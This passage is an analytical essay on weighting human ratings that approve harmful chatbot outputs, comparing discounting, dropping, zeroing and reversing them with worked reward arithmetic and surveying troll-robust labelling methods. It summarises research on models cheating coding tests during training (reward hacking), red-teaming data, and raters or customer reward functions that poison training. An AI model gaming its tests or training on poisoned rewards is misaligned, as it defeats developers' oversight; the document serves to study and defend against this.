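Harsanyi's rule covers people who approve of an output because it hurts somebody, but many people approve despite the harm. A fraudster who likes a convincing phishing email usually wants money, and would be just as happy to get it without a victim. But the stalker wouldn't be satisfied with a plan that left the woman unafraid. A useful test for telling these cases apart is whether the person would be equally pleased with the same benefit if nobody got hurt.

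Harsanyi's list of excluded preferences doesn't include greed. In Russell's formula, the fraudster's $c$, the weight placed on the victim's welfare, is about zero, so ignoring negative values of $c$ changes nothing. If 21 gang members share one victim's savings, and each gains 1 while the victim loses 20, the total is +1 under both Harsanyi's rule and Bentham's.

One remedy is to say that nobody has a legitimate interest in money gained by fraud. Harsanyi mentions a proposal of this kind by the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who thought people are obliged to respect only one another's legitimate interests. But a developer who adopts this remedy needs a view about what people are entitled to, and can't get it from the ratings.

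Ignoring every approval of an output that makes someone worse off would go too far. Suppose a user likes a chatbot's plan for a birthday party that will keep the neighbours awake until eleven. The user's enjoyment and the neighbours' sleep should both count. Weighing the two is a sensible way to decide and doesn't insult the neighbours.

Most harmful approvals are probably more like the fraudster's than the stalker's. The people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments who preferred flattering replies had no evident wish to hurt the other person in the quarrel. A developer who followed Harsanyi and left out only malicious ratings would still train on nearly all of these. The argument for reducing their weight has to rest on harm to the other person or to the users themselves.

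### Harm to oneself

Suppose a user wants to hear that it is safe to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The chatbot wrongly agrees, and the user likes the answer. No malice or third person is involved, but Harsanyi would still not take the approval at face value. He distinguishes manifest preferences, which people show in their behaviour, from true ones. Manifest preferences may rest on a false belief, careless reasoning or strong emotion. He counts only true preferences, which are what people would want if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a suitable state of mind. This user wants to stay well, and would have wanted the truth about the medicine.

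The obvious objection is paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, argues that Harsanyi is inconsistent, and potentially hostile to individual freedom, because he bases his theory on people's decisions under risk and then throws out those that seem rash or excited. The danger is real because nobody can observe a true preference. A company that disapproves of smoking or dangerous sports could tell itself that its users would disapprove too if they thought about it properly.

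However, Harsanyi's rule doesn't allow a developer to ignore a well-informed choice. Suppose a mountaineer knows that a route is dangerous and likes the chatbot's accurate advice on how to climb it. On Harsanyi's account, the mountaineer's own preferences determine how bad the danger is for him. A developer can't put the harm at 20 and the value of the climb at 1 if the mountaineer, knowing the facts, thinks the climb is worth it. Under Bentham's sum, by contrast, his informed consent doesn't change the total if the climb is likely to bring him more pain than pleasure. The charge of paternalism therefore applies to Bentham's view, which counts everything, at least as much as to Harsanyi's, which leaves some things out.

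Goodin defends overriding preferences by arguing that disregarding somebody's vote is milder than forcing them to do something, and that overriding a preference is easier to justify when the person will later be grateful. The first point is only partly true of chatbots. Ignoring the thumbs-up leaves the user free to stop taking the medicine, but the change in training affects what the chatbot tells other people, who never gave a rating.

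A developer could tell a sample of these users what was wrong with the answer and ask whether they still approve of it. If users withdraw their approval, their first rating didn't reflect what they wanted, so leaving it out is hardly paternalism. Users who understand the risk and still approve have a strong claim to have their ratings counted, as long as they are the only ones at risk.

### The preference, the output or the person

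Harsanyi's argument does not support the simplest way for a developer to exclude the stalker's hostile preferences, which is to ignore everything he ever rated. Harsanyi says that a person who displays ill will remains a member of the moral community, though "not with his whole personality". Only the hostile part should be excluded. The stalker's wish to frighten somebody is no reason to ignore his wish for a clear recipe or a working spreadsheet formula.

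Suppose a rater has rated 200 responses and two of the ratings express malice. Ignoring him altogether would also discard his ordinary satisfaction with the other 198. It can also hurt other people. If he is colour-blind and approves of charts that he can read, his ratings help other colour-blind users. A developer may have grounds to distrust all the ratings of someone who is trying to sabotage the training, because they may be unreliable as evidence, but his satisfaction with a good recipe still matters just as much.

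Another option is to ignore all approval of certain outputs, which is much more practical because the developer can see the output but not the user's motives. But a page on how stalkers find addresses might please both a stalker and a woman who is hiding from one, and ignoring every approval of the page would discard hers along with his. A man might also give a thumbs-up to a fair and accurate criticism of a colleague's report purely because he hopes it will humiliate her. The output is fine, and so is training the chatbot to write honest criticism, but his spite is not a reason to do so.

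Harsanyi's argument applies most directly to the preference itself, which a developer can sometimes identify from the conversation. The stalker stated his purpose in the request, so there is little doubt why he gave a thumbs-up. When the conversation gives no clue, developers have to judge by the output and accept that they will wrongly count some ratings and wrongly discount others.

Even a single rating can mix good and bad reasons. The stalker may have liked the plan partly because it came in short numbered steps. That preference is harmless, but a thumbs-up can't separate it from his approval of the harmful content. The developer loses little by ignoring the rating, because it can learn that people like numbered steps from their ratings of recipes and repair guides.

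### Are preferences the wrong target?

Harsanyi and Bentham disagree about which satisfactions to add up, but others think a chatbot's training shouldn't aim at satisfaction at all. One reason is that getting what you prefer isn't always good for you. Sobel points out that some preferences stem from morality, patriotism or team spirit. If satisfying any preference automatically made its holder better off, nobody could knowingly sacrifice their own wellbeing for a moral cause. A user may rightly approve of advice to give away much of her savings and still end up worse off, so her rating is a poor measure of how much good the answer did her.

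A chatbot can also manufacture satisfaction. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, observes that we can satisfy a preference either by changing the facts to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the facts. Zinke thinks that changing the preference is sometimes right. Helping a person accept an injury that won't heal may be an example. But a policy rewarded only for satisfaction would do equally well by solving people's problems or by teaching them to expect less. This also weakens Goodin's appeal to later gratitude, since the chatbot may have helped produce that gratitude.

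Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject preferences as the target altogether. They dispute the assumptions that preferences adequately represent human values, that rational people essentially maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and that AI systems should be aligned with the preferences of one or more people. They would align a system with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and have all stakeholders negotiate those standards.

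People already judge conduct in many jobs by what the role includes. A good pharmacist refuses a forged prescription because filling it isn't part of the job, without weighing the customer's pleasure against the likely damage. Similarly, helping the fraudster or the stalker is outside a chatbot's role, whatever the motive. For the mountaineer and the patient, the standard could be to give accurate information about the risks and leave the decision to them. With this approach, the developer doesn't have to work out whether someone approved of an output because of its harm or despite it.

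A defender of preferences can reply that people still have to negotiate the standards, and if all their preferences count, a prejudiced majority could agree on a role that serves its prejudice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards that promote mutual benefit and limit harm, but the parties may disagree about what counts as harm. Somebody then has to decide whether malicious preferences should count in the negotiation, which is the question Harsanyi tried to answer. Moving from preferences to roles shifts that question to the writing of standards, where it may be easier to answer because people can debate a written standard in public before any individual rating depends on it.

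The defender can also say that role standards are good only because people are better off living with them. Harsanyi justifies the rule about promises this way. If so, preferences are still fundamental, and the standards are a means of satisfying them. The two sides could then agree on almost everything a developer should do but disagree about why.

Both sides can still use ratings. Even a strict standard leaves many acceptable answers to most requests, and ratings can help choose among them on length, tone, order and choice of examples. Similarly, a good pharmacist won't fill a forged prescription but will explain a real one in whichever way the customer finds easiest to follow.

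## What is the difference between discounting, dropping, zeroing and reversing a rating?

Harsanyi would give the stalker's pleasure in his plan no weight. A developer who agrees could implement "no weight" in several ways, each of which trains the chatbot differently. Discounting a rating means giving it less weight than others. Dropping it means giving it a weight of zero, so that training ignores it. Zeroing the reward means keeping the response in training but scoring it zero. Reversing a rating means counting an approval as a disapproval.

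Someone can easily do one of these while meaning to do another. Suppose a database stores a thumbs-up as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0. Setting the weight on the stalker's rating to 0 drops the rating, but setting the rating itself to 0 reverses it, because the database then records that he disliked the plan.

### A hundred people compare two answers

Suppose 100 people compare a stalking plan with a polite refusal. Forty of them are careful raters, of whom 4 choose the plan and 36 the refusal. The other 60 all choose the plan. With only one pair to fit, the Bradley–Terry gap between the two scores is the logarithm of a ratio:

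$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{\text{total weight for the harmful answer}}{\text{total weight for the safe answer}}$$

The table shows the gap for four ways of treating the 60. The last column shows how often the trained policy would write the plan, assuming the starting model wrote both answers equally often, $\beta$ was 0.5 and training reached its optimum.

| Treatment of the 60 | Weight for harmful | Weight for safe | Gap | Policy writes harmful |
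|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 64 | 36 | +0.58 | 76% |
| Half weight | 34 | 36 | −0.06 | 47% |
| Drop | 4 | 36 | −2.20 | 1.2% |
| Reverse | 4 | 96 | −3.18 | 0.2% |

Counting the ratings at half weight brings the answers almost level, and the policy still writes the plan nearly half the time. The refusal comes out ahead only if each of the 60 ratings counts for less than 32/60, or about 0.53. Enough approvals can outweigh any fixed discount, as with the cruel story about the classmate. With 600 such raters, the limit would be about 0.05.

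Dropping the 60 ratings leaves only those of the careful raters, who preferred the refusal 9 to 1. Reversing the 60 instead makes the reward model predict that 96% of people would choose the refusal, although only 90% of the careful raters did. It also reduces the 4 dissenters' share of the total weight from 10% to 4%, even if they had a good reason to dissent, such as the refusal being rude.

Reversing a comparison means swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the loss function. This differs from giving the 60 ratings a weight of −1, which would make the total weight for the plan 4 − 60 = −56. Training could then lower the loss without limit by pushing the gap towards minus infinity.

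### Four responses to one prompt

A developer can also intervene later, while training the policy on responses it has just generated. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, the policy generates several responses to one prompt, and their mean reward is the baseline subtracted from each response's reward. Suppose four responses score 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the first is a stalking plan that the reward model predicts people will like. The mean is 0.5, so the plan gets an update of +0.5 and becomes more likely.

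| Treatment of the harmful response | Mean | Harmful response | Second response | Third and fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave as it stands | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.3 each |
| Drop | 0.5 | none | +0.1 | −0.3 each |
| Zero the reward | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.35 | −0.05 each |
| Set the reward to −1 | 0 | −1 | +0.6 | +0.2 each |

Zero weight and zero reward therefore have different effects. With zero weight, the policy learns nothing from the plan, so training does not directly discourage a policy that already writes such plans. With zero reward, training treats the plan as worth less than the other three and pushes the policy away from it. Halving the weight on the update leaves the plan with +0.25, and halving its reward leaves it with +0.125, so either discount still makes the plan more likely.

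Dropping a rating can still make the harmful response more likely if its score stays in the mean. In the table, the plan gets no update, but its score of 1 raises the mean, so the updates for the other three responses add up to −0.5. Because probabilities must sum to one, some of the probability those responses lose can go to the plan. Leaving the plan out of the mean as well avoids this. The mean of the other three scores is 0.33, which gives updates of +0.27, −0.13 and −0.13, and these sum to zero before rounding.

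Zeroing works here only because the other responses score above zero. If they were three clumsy refusals, each scoring 0, a zeroed plan would get no update. Zero is also an arbitrary point on the Bradley–Terry scale. If we subtract 5 from all four scores, they become −4, −4.4, −4.8 and −4.8. Zeroing the plan then raises its score from −4 to 0, far above the new mean of −3.5, and gives it an update of +3.5. A developer who wants to discourage a response has to give it a score that is low compared with the rest of the group.

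*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works through the same arithmetic for programming tasks. The model being trained could cheat a basic automatic test, and a more thorough check caught some of the cheats. A response that passed the basic test scored 3.5 and an ordinary failure scored 0.5. In a group of 16 responses with four cheats and twelve failures, each cheat gets an update of +2.25 before any rescaling. If all four cheats are caught and scored as ordinary failures, all 16 scores are equal and no response gets an update. Any score between 0.5 and 3.5 still rewards the cheats. A score of −2.5, which is as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is above it, gives each cheat an update of −2.25.

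When Li and colleagues checked the groups with the fewest passing responses and scored caught cheats at −2.5, cheating largely disappeared in training. When they scored caught cheats as ordinary failures, checking those groups worked no better than checking random ones. They assume that their check for cheating is reliable, which is easier to ensure for a computer program than for harmful advice.

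They also give a formula for groups with mixed scores. A response's update becomes its exact opposite when the reward is set to twice the mean of the other responses' scores minus the response's original score. For the stalking plan that is 2 × 0.33 − 1 = −0.33, which produces an update of −0.5. Setting the reward to −1 instead produces a negative update twice as large as the positive one from the original approval. It also gives the two mediocre responses positive updates, so the policy learns to write more responses like them only because they were grouped with a terrible one.

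Dropping can do more when a model learns by copying examples, because the model never sees the removed ones. In one experiment in *Countdown-Code* (2026), the researchers removed every cheating example from the set the model first learned to imitate, then ran the usual reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero throughout. Penalising cheating during reinforcement learning also preserved the model's honest performance, but it required continual detection, whereas the examples had to be filtered only once.

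### The weight a rater deserves

Suppose that one of two answers really is better by an independent standard, and that a rater picks it with probability $q$. Before anyone votes, the developer thinks each answer equally likely to be the better one. The rater then chooses the refusal. That happens with probability $q$ if the refusal is better and $1-q$ if it is worse, so the vote multiplies the odds in favour of the refusal by $q/(1-q)$. A second independent rater multiplies them again. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the developer can simply add up votes if each one has the weight

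$$w = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that this weighting gives the best chance of a correct verdict when raters are independent and $q$ is known, as *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) recounts.

| Chance of being right ($q$) | Weight | Compared with $q = 0.9$ | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +2.20 | 1 | Full weight |
| 0.75 | +1.10 | 0.5 | Discount |
| 0.6 | +0.41 | 0.18 | Discount |
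| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Drop |
| 0.25 | −1.10 | −0.5 | Reverse, at half weight |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | −1 | Reverse |

Developers should drop the ratings of a contractor who clicks at random, because they carry no information, and reverse those of one who reliably chooses the worst response. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025), which applies the formula to voting, points out that a voter who is usually wrong still provides valuable information.

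Some papers use a different scale. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) defines the weight as the probability that a rating matches the true preference rather than its opposite. On this scale, 1 means trust the rating, ½ means learn nothing from it, and 0 means reverse it. A weight of ½ therefore drops the rating, whereas it only discounted the rating in the example with 100 raters.

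The formula estimates which answer is probably better, while the Bradley–Terry gap predicts how many people would choose it, and the two can differ a great deal. If the careful raters are right 90% of the time and the other 60 are right 75% of the time, the formula gives each of the 60 exactly half the weight of a careful rater. The refusal is then ahead by the equivalent of two careful votes, which makes the odds 81 to 1 that it is the better answer. But the gap fitted with the same weights is only −0.06, and the policy in the first table still writes the plan 47% of the time. Putting reliability weights into the usual loss can give the gap the right sign but leave it far too small.

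*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) uses reliability in another way. It assumes that a known fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are the wrong way round, and changes the loss so that on average it equals the loss for clean labels. The idea is easiest to see with shares. If a fraction $s$ of the recorded ratings favour $A$, the true share is

$$p = \frac{s-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

If 70% of ratings favor $A$ and a fifth of all labels are flipped, the true share is 0.5/0.6, or 83%. If half the labels are flipped, the ratings contain no information about the true share, so the formula divides by zero.

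### When the formula fails

The reliability weight depends on $q$, which a developer can't estimate from the ratings alone. Luo and colleagues show that their model would fit the data equally well if someone reversed every label and also exchanged every trusted weight for a reversed one. Their method chooses between these two fits by starting from an ordinary fit that trusts all the labels, which is sensible when most ratings are right. Among the 100 raters, however, the stalking plan leads by 64 to 36, so the method would start by favoring it. To estimate $q$, a developer needs some comparisons whose right answer is known from a source other than the ratings.

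The raters must also make their mistakes independently. If the refusal is better and 60 independent raters are each right 75% of the time, the chance that they all choose the plan is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. If they all do choose it, then they share a motive, somebody organised them, or 75% is the wrong figure for this kind of request. If 59 of them copied the first, the group provides only as much evidence as one person, and its total weight is 1.10 instead of 66.

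Finally, the formula assumes that raters won't change their behaviour in response to it. If a group of saboteurs finds out that the developer reverses their ratings, they can give a thumbs-down to every response they want the chatbot to write more often, and each of them regains the influence of a trusted rater. If the developer dropped their ratings instead, their clicks would have no effect. Raters have an incentive to misreport even in ordinary training. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that fitting one Bradley–Terry model to many people's comparisons amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. Voters under that rule can sometimes get a better result by lying about their preferences.

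Wrongly reversing a rating also does more harm than wrongly dropping it. Dropping a sound rating loses one vote for the right answer, while reversing it loses that vote and adds one for the wrong answer. If the 60 raters were like the crime novelist with the poisoning scene, reversing their ratings would train the chatbot to refuse harmless fiction. Reversal makes sense when the developer has good grounds to think that a rating favors the wrong answer, but a suspicion that the rating is worthless justifies only dropping it.

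### What dropping leaves behind

Dropping the 60 ratings looked good in the first example because it left 40 from careful raters. Often there are no careful raters. People who ask for stalking plans usually rate the answers themselves. Suppose ten such people compared a plan with a refusal and all chose the plan.

At full weight, the ratings total 10 to 0 against the refusal, and at half weight they total 5 to 0. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is infinite in both cases. In practice, ratings of similar responses and limits on the size of scores keep the gap finite, so a discount has some effect, but it can't put the refusal ahead when nobody voted for it. Dropping the ten ratings leaves 0 to 0, which gives no information about either answer. Only reversing them produces a preference for the refusal from these ratings alone.

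The reward model will still score the stalking plan, based on ratings of answers to harmless requests, where people like detailed answers that do everything they asked. A thorough stalking plan resembles a thorough travel plan, and a refusal resembles the unhelpful answers people mark down.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected one set of comparisons about which response was more helpful and another about which was more harmful. Reward models trained only on the first set did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful response in the second. Reward models that had learned nothing about harm would have been right about half the time, so these had learned to prefer the more harmful response.

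Siththaranjan and colleagues found a similar pattern using the same Anthropic data. They gave reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. A model trained only on helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful response higher for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness comparisons. But on ordinary requests, the harmlessness model scored the more helpful answer higher only 49.5% of the time, which is no better than chance. For a model trained on both sets, the figures were 25.1% on jailbreak prompts and 68.2% on ordinary requests. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, suggests that the two goals conflict because helpfulness comparisons favour detail while harmlessness comparisons favour refusal.

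A developer who drops approvals of harmful output therefore needs to replace them with another signal, such as comparisons by people who didn't make the request, or a separate safety score with a rule for combining it with the approval ratings.

### Anthropic's red-teaming labels

Anthropic reversed the ratings in its 2022 harmlessness data, knowing that they favoured the more harmful response. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to red-team the model, which means trying to provoke harmful behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery. At each turn, the workers saw two responses and were told to choose the more harmful one. The reward model was then trained to give the other response the higher score.

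Anthropic had written the workers' instruction, so it knew the direction of their labels without having to guess their motives. But the instruction did not guarantee that the labels were accurate. On a sample of about 320 comparisons from the test data, the researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

*Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes the model trained on both sets of labels as significantly more harmless than the one trained on helpfulness alone. But Bai and colleagues found the two sets hard to combine. At an earlier stage of the project, many of their models gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

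They attributed this partly to their data collection, in which the response a worker chose also became the next turn of the conversation. Helpfulness conversations therefore improved as they went on, and red-teaming conversations got worse. After the first turn, the policy was never exposed to a really good reply to a harmful request. The researchers wanted a model, nicknamed a "hostage negotiator", that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it. But the model could learn only what to avoid from the reversed labels, and a flat "I can't answer that" was enough to get a high score.

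In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) later read about 4,200 conversations from this data in which the final response had counted as the more harmless of the two. In 43.7% of them the winning response was still harmful, and had won only because the other was worse. In another 44.5% the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. Only 11.8% contained an acceptable refusal or a useful explanation of the harm. Reversing a choice between two bad responses identifies the less bad one, and a reward model trained on many such pairs may learn to treat a failure to answer as good behaviour.

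Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They planned to ask workers in future work to choose the best response, which would make reversal unnecessary. They had tried something similar early on, but some workers got confused when they had to provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the least harmful result, and often entered the wrong choice.

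## Should the weight depend on who gave the rating?

Anthropic could safely reverse its red-teaming labels because it had told the workers to choose the more harmful response. Developers rarely know this much about the source of a rating, which may be a user, a paid rater or a customer who supplies a reward function. To give each source its own weight, they usually have to judge its reliability from its past ratings. This can expose careless or dishonest people, but it works much less well on people who honestly want harmful output.

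### Checking labels against predictions

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested several ways of doing this at Meta. Their benchmark, SafetyMix, concerns labels for a safety classifier, not rewards for a chatbot's responses. Simulated users submit short texts and mark each one safe or unsafe. Helpers label everything correctly, while ordinary trolls give the wrong label 80% of the time. Crowdworkers wrote and labelled the texts for an earlier project, so the researchers know the right answers.

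Each training set had 200 texts, about ten per user, and half the users were trolls. The basic method has four steps:

1. Split the texts into several equal parts, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside, train a classifier on the others, and use it to predict the labels in the fold it hasn't seen. Repeat this for every fold.
3. Compare each prediction with the user's label.
4. Remove suspicious data and train a final classifier on the rest.

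Per-example removal discards every label that disagrees with its prediction. Per-user removal discards all of a user's labels if the share that disagree with their predictions is above a threshold. A combined method discards all labels from the worst users, then the labels from everyone else that disagree with their predictions.

The researchers also tried a softer score for each label:

$$\text{score} = \alpha f + (1-\alpha)\,g$$

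Here $f$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's label, $g$ is the average of $f$ over the same user's other labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and a label's $f$ is 0.4. The label scores 0.65 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but only 0.3 if they average 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, the developer would keep the label in the first case and remove it in the second.

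The table shows the final classifier's error on 1,000 correctly labelled texts. Safe and unsafe texts count equally towards the error, so guessing would give about 50%.

| Treatment | All helpers | Half flip labels | Half call everything safe | Half submit only unsafe text and call it safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Per-example removal | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
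| Both | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Soft score | 4% | 15% | 17% | 30% |
| Perfect knowledge of the trolls | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Against trolls who flip labels, a user's record helps most when combined with a check on each label. Per-user removal alone does worse than per-example removal, partly because it also discards the fifth of texts that these trolls label correctly. Flipping disputed labels left an error of 23%, compared with 19% for removing them. Most of the methods also do slightly worse when everyone is honest, because they remove some helpers' labels by mistake.

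### Users who submit only unsafe text

The users in the last column are the closest to harmful approval. Ju and colleagues call them gaslight trolls. They submit only texts that are hard to recognise as unsafe, for instance because they contain no swear words, and mark them all as safe. None of the methods beat ordinary training, which had an error of 21%. Per-user removal raised the error to 38%.

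Ju and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that part of the problem may be that the texts are difficult and the data is unbalanced, since nobody supplied correctly labelled examples of such texts. If a tenth of the helpers' 100 texts are unsafe, as in the pool they came from, the training set has about 10 unsafe texts marked unsafe and 100 unsafe texts marked safe. The classifiers that check the labels learn from the same data.

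This can't be the whole explanation, because removing every troll also leaves no correctly labelled examples of the difficult texts, yet it cuts the error to 5%. Mistakenly removing helpers doesn't explain it either, since per-user removal took out 63% of the trolls' texts and none of the helpers'. It is unclear why removing most of the bad data gave a worse result than removing none.

If a developer applied these methods to approval ratings, they would also give a stalker an excellent record. Nearly everyone who rates a stalking plan has asked for one, so a model trained on the ratings would predict a thumbs-up, and the stalker's rating would match. His ratings of recipes would probably match other people's as well. Unlike the trolls in SafetyMix, who make false claims about whether a text is safe, he truthfully reports that he liked the plan.

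### A test on real conversations

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a public website where adults in the United States could talk to Meta's chatbot and give each of its messages a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, the site asked for a reason, such as that the message was off topic, incorrect or rude. Meta planned to filter the data based on users' records before training on it.

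When this feedback is sound and the user is honest, discarding it gives up a chance to improve the model. In a separate study with crowdworkers, Shuster and colleagues report that people judged 33.2% of the responses of an earlier model, BlenderBot 2, to be good. One method of training on simple good-or-bad ratings raised this to 37.8%. Asking people to correct the part of the system that had failed, such as a poor search query, raised it to 42.0%.

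To test their methods on the public conversations, Ju and colleagues had crowdworkers judge 527 user messages, with three people voting on each. The soft score, which also takes account of the user's other messages, identified the bad messages more accurately than a method based on each message alone.

Bad behaviour was common enough to matter. Crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages to be of poor quality and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate, which is about 13% of all messages. But the test measured what people typed, not which responses they approved of. It supports the idea that rude users tend to be rude repeatedly, but it doesn't show whether they also give unreliable thumbs-ups.

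### Several people rate the same answer

Another approach is to ask several people to rate the same item and study where they agree. The usual method dates from a 1979 paper by the statisticians Dawid and Skene. It assumes that every item has a true label, which nobody observes, and that each rater has their own error rates. One rater may miss half of all unsafe responses but never call a safe one unsafe, while another may catch every unsafe response but call many safe ones unsafe.

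Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply this method to comparisons between a chatbot's responses. The true label $t$ can be that the first response is better, that the second is better or that they tie. For each rater $j$, the method estimates $C^{(j)}_{tk}$, the probability that the rater gives label $k$ when the truth is $t$. The probability of each possible truth is then

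$$P(t \mid \text{ratings}) \;\propto\; \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j},$$

where $\pi_t$ is how common that truth is overall and $y_j$ is the label that rater $j$ gave. The method starts with a guess at the true labels, uses them to estimate everyone's error rates, uses those rates to improve the labels, and repeats until the numbers settle.

The result can contradict the majority of raters. Suppose 90% of responses are safe, and four people rate one response. Three of them, who are wrong 95% of the time, call it safe. The fourth, who is right 95% of the time, calls it unsafe. The method gives odds of about 14,000 to 1 that the response is unsafe, because a "safe" rating from someone who is nearly always wrong is strong evidence that the response is unsafe.

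Huang, Zong and colleagues also give each comparison a weight in training, according to how far the reliable raters agree. They measure agreement with a number $s$, which is 1 if everyone chose the same response and 0 for an even split, and set the weight to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{s}{\lambda} + 1\right),$$

where $\lambda$ controls how steeply the weight rises. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and equally reliable raters, a vote of 5 to 0 gets a weight of 0.98 and a vote of 3 to 2 gets 0.53. They report better results than standard training, but the formula never gives a weight below one half. If the method picks a winner in a bitterly disputed comparison, the winner still has a good deal of influence.

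In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) borrowed a similar method, latent class analysis, from research on essay marking. It sorts items into two groups based on how each user rated them. In the simulations, 50 users labelled 200 texts, with five users per text, and trolls made up either half or 90% of the users. When 90% of the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 95% of the time, the method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy and always did better than a majority vote. When the trolls labelled at random, it did badly, sometimes worse than a majority vote.

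However, the method can't fit a user who has given only one kind of label, so it has to leave out anyone who calls everything safe, including every gaslight troll. If there are many such users, too little data may remain to fit the model. The method also needs other users to rate the same text, which Ilagan acknowledges could raise privacy concerns if the text comes from somebody's conversation with the chatbot. Ilagan did not directly compare the method with the SafetyMix methods.

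### What tells the method who is right?

As with Luo and colleagues' method, the ratings alone can't show which of two opposed groups is reliable and which is reversing its answers. Researchers have dealt with this by adding an assumption or outside knowledge.

Ilagan assumes that most of the texts are safe, so the larger group must be the safe one. This is reasonable across all of a decent chatbot's responses. But if a developer looked only at responses to requests for help with stalking, most might be harmful, and the method would then swap the labels and treat the honest raters as trolls.

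Another possibility is to trust the larger group of raters. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add a trust number $\alpha_k$ for each source $k$ to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{source } k \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

Training follows a source's ratings when $\alpha_k$ is positive, ignores them when it is zero, and reverses them when it is negative. Training starts with equal trust in every source and equal scores for all responses, so the larger side determines the direction of the first step. After that, sources that agree with that direction gain trust and the others lose it.

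In simulations, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable sources and one hostile one, but in none with one reliable source and three hostile ones. Hosseini and colleagues used simulated raters and robot-control tasks, not language models, but the same problem would arise with a chatbot. When users ask for help with stalking, most of the raters are people who want that help, so the method would learn to reverse the ratings of anyone who disagreed with them.

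The simulations also included a source that reversed its ratings only some of the time. Its trust ended near or slightly above zero, so training mostly ignored its ratings. That seems a sensible way to treat the contractor who sometimes chose the worst response on purpose, because nobody could tell which of his ratings to reverse.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, use something the developer already knows, which is that one model is better than another. They show users one answer from each model. If people who pay attention prefer the stronger model's answer a fraction $\mu$ of the time, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ chooses it with probability

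$$\tfrac12 + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac12\right).$$

A fully attentive user has an $\eta$ of 1, and one who clicks at random has 0. With one pair of models, $\mu$ was 0.74, so an attentive user would choose the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a random clicker would choose it in about 25.

Cai and Li simulated 400 users and removed the 20% who seemed least attentive. With this pair of models, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version from 60% to 64%. Knowing exactly which users were attentive would have raised it to 67%. When both answers came from the same model, $\mu$ was 0.5, so attentive users looked the same as random clickers and filtering made no difference.

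The method doesn't allow for hostile users, since $\eta$ can't be negative. It can also treat a reasonable preference as carelessness. If the stronger model refuses to write poisoning scenes, a crime novelist will keep choosing the weaker one, and the method will treat the novelist like somebody who clicks at random.

### When a customer supplies the reward

A single source can also supply every reward in a training run. Some companies let customers adapt a model with their own reward function, a program that scores the model's responses. The company then uses those scores to update the model. If the program gives harmful responses high scores, by design or by accident, the updates can undo the model's safety training.

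Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, propose testing the reward function with responses that the company already knows to be harmful. The company first trains a separate model to produce them. For each prompt, it mixes some of these test responses with the policy's own and sends them all to the customer's program without revealing which are which. It then calculates a statistic called the reward divergence:

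$$\delta = \text{mean reward of the test responses} - \text{mean reward of the policy's responses}$$

If $\delta$ is negative, the company uses the rewards as they are. If it is zero or positive, the company changes the sign of every reward in the group. The policy then trains only on its own responses.

Suppose the test responses average 8, and the policy has written two refusals that score 1 each and a harmful plan that scores 7. The policy's mean is 3, so $\delta$ is 5 and the company reverses the rewards to −1, −1 and −7. Subtracting their mean of −3 gives each refusal an update of +2 and the plan an update of −4, before any rescaling. Without the reversal, the plan would have got +4.

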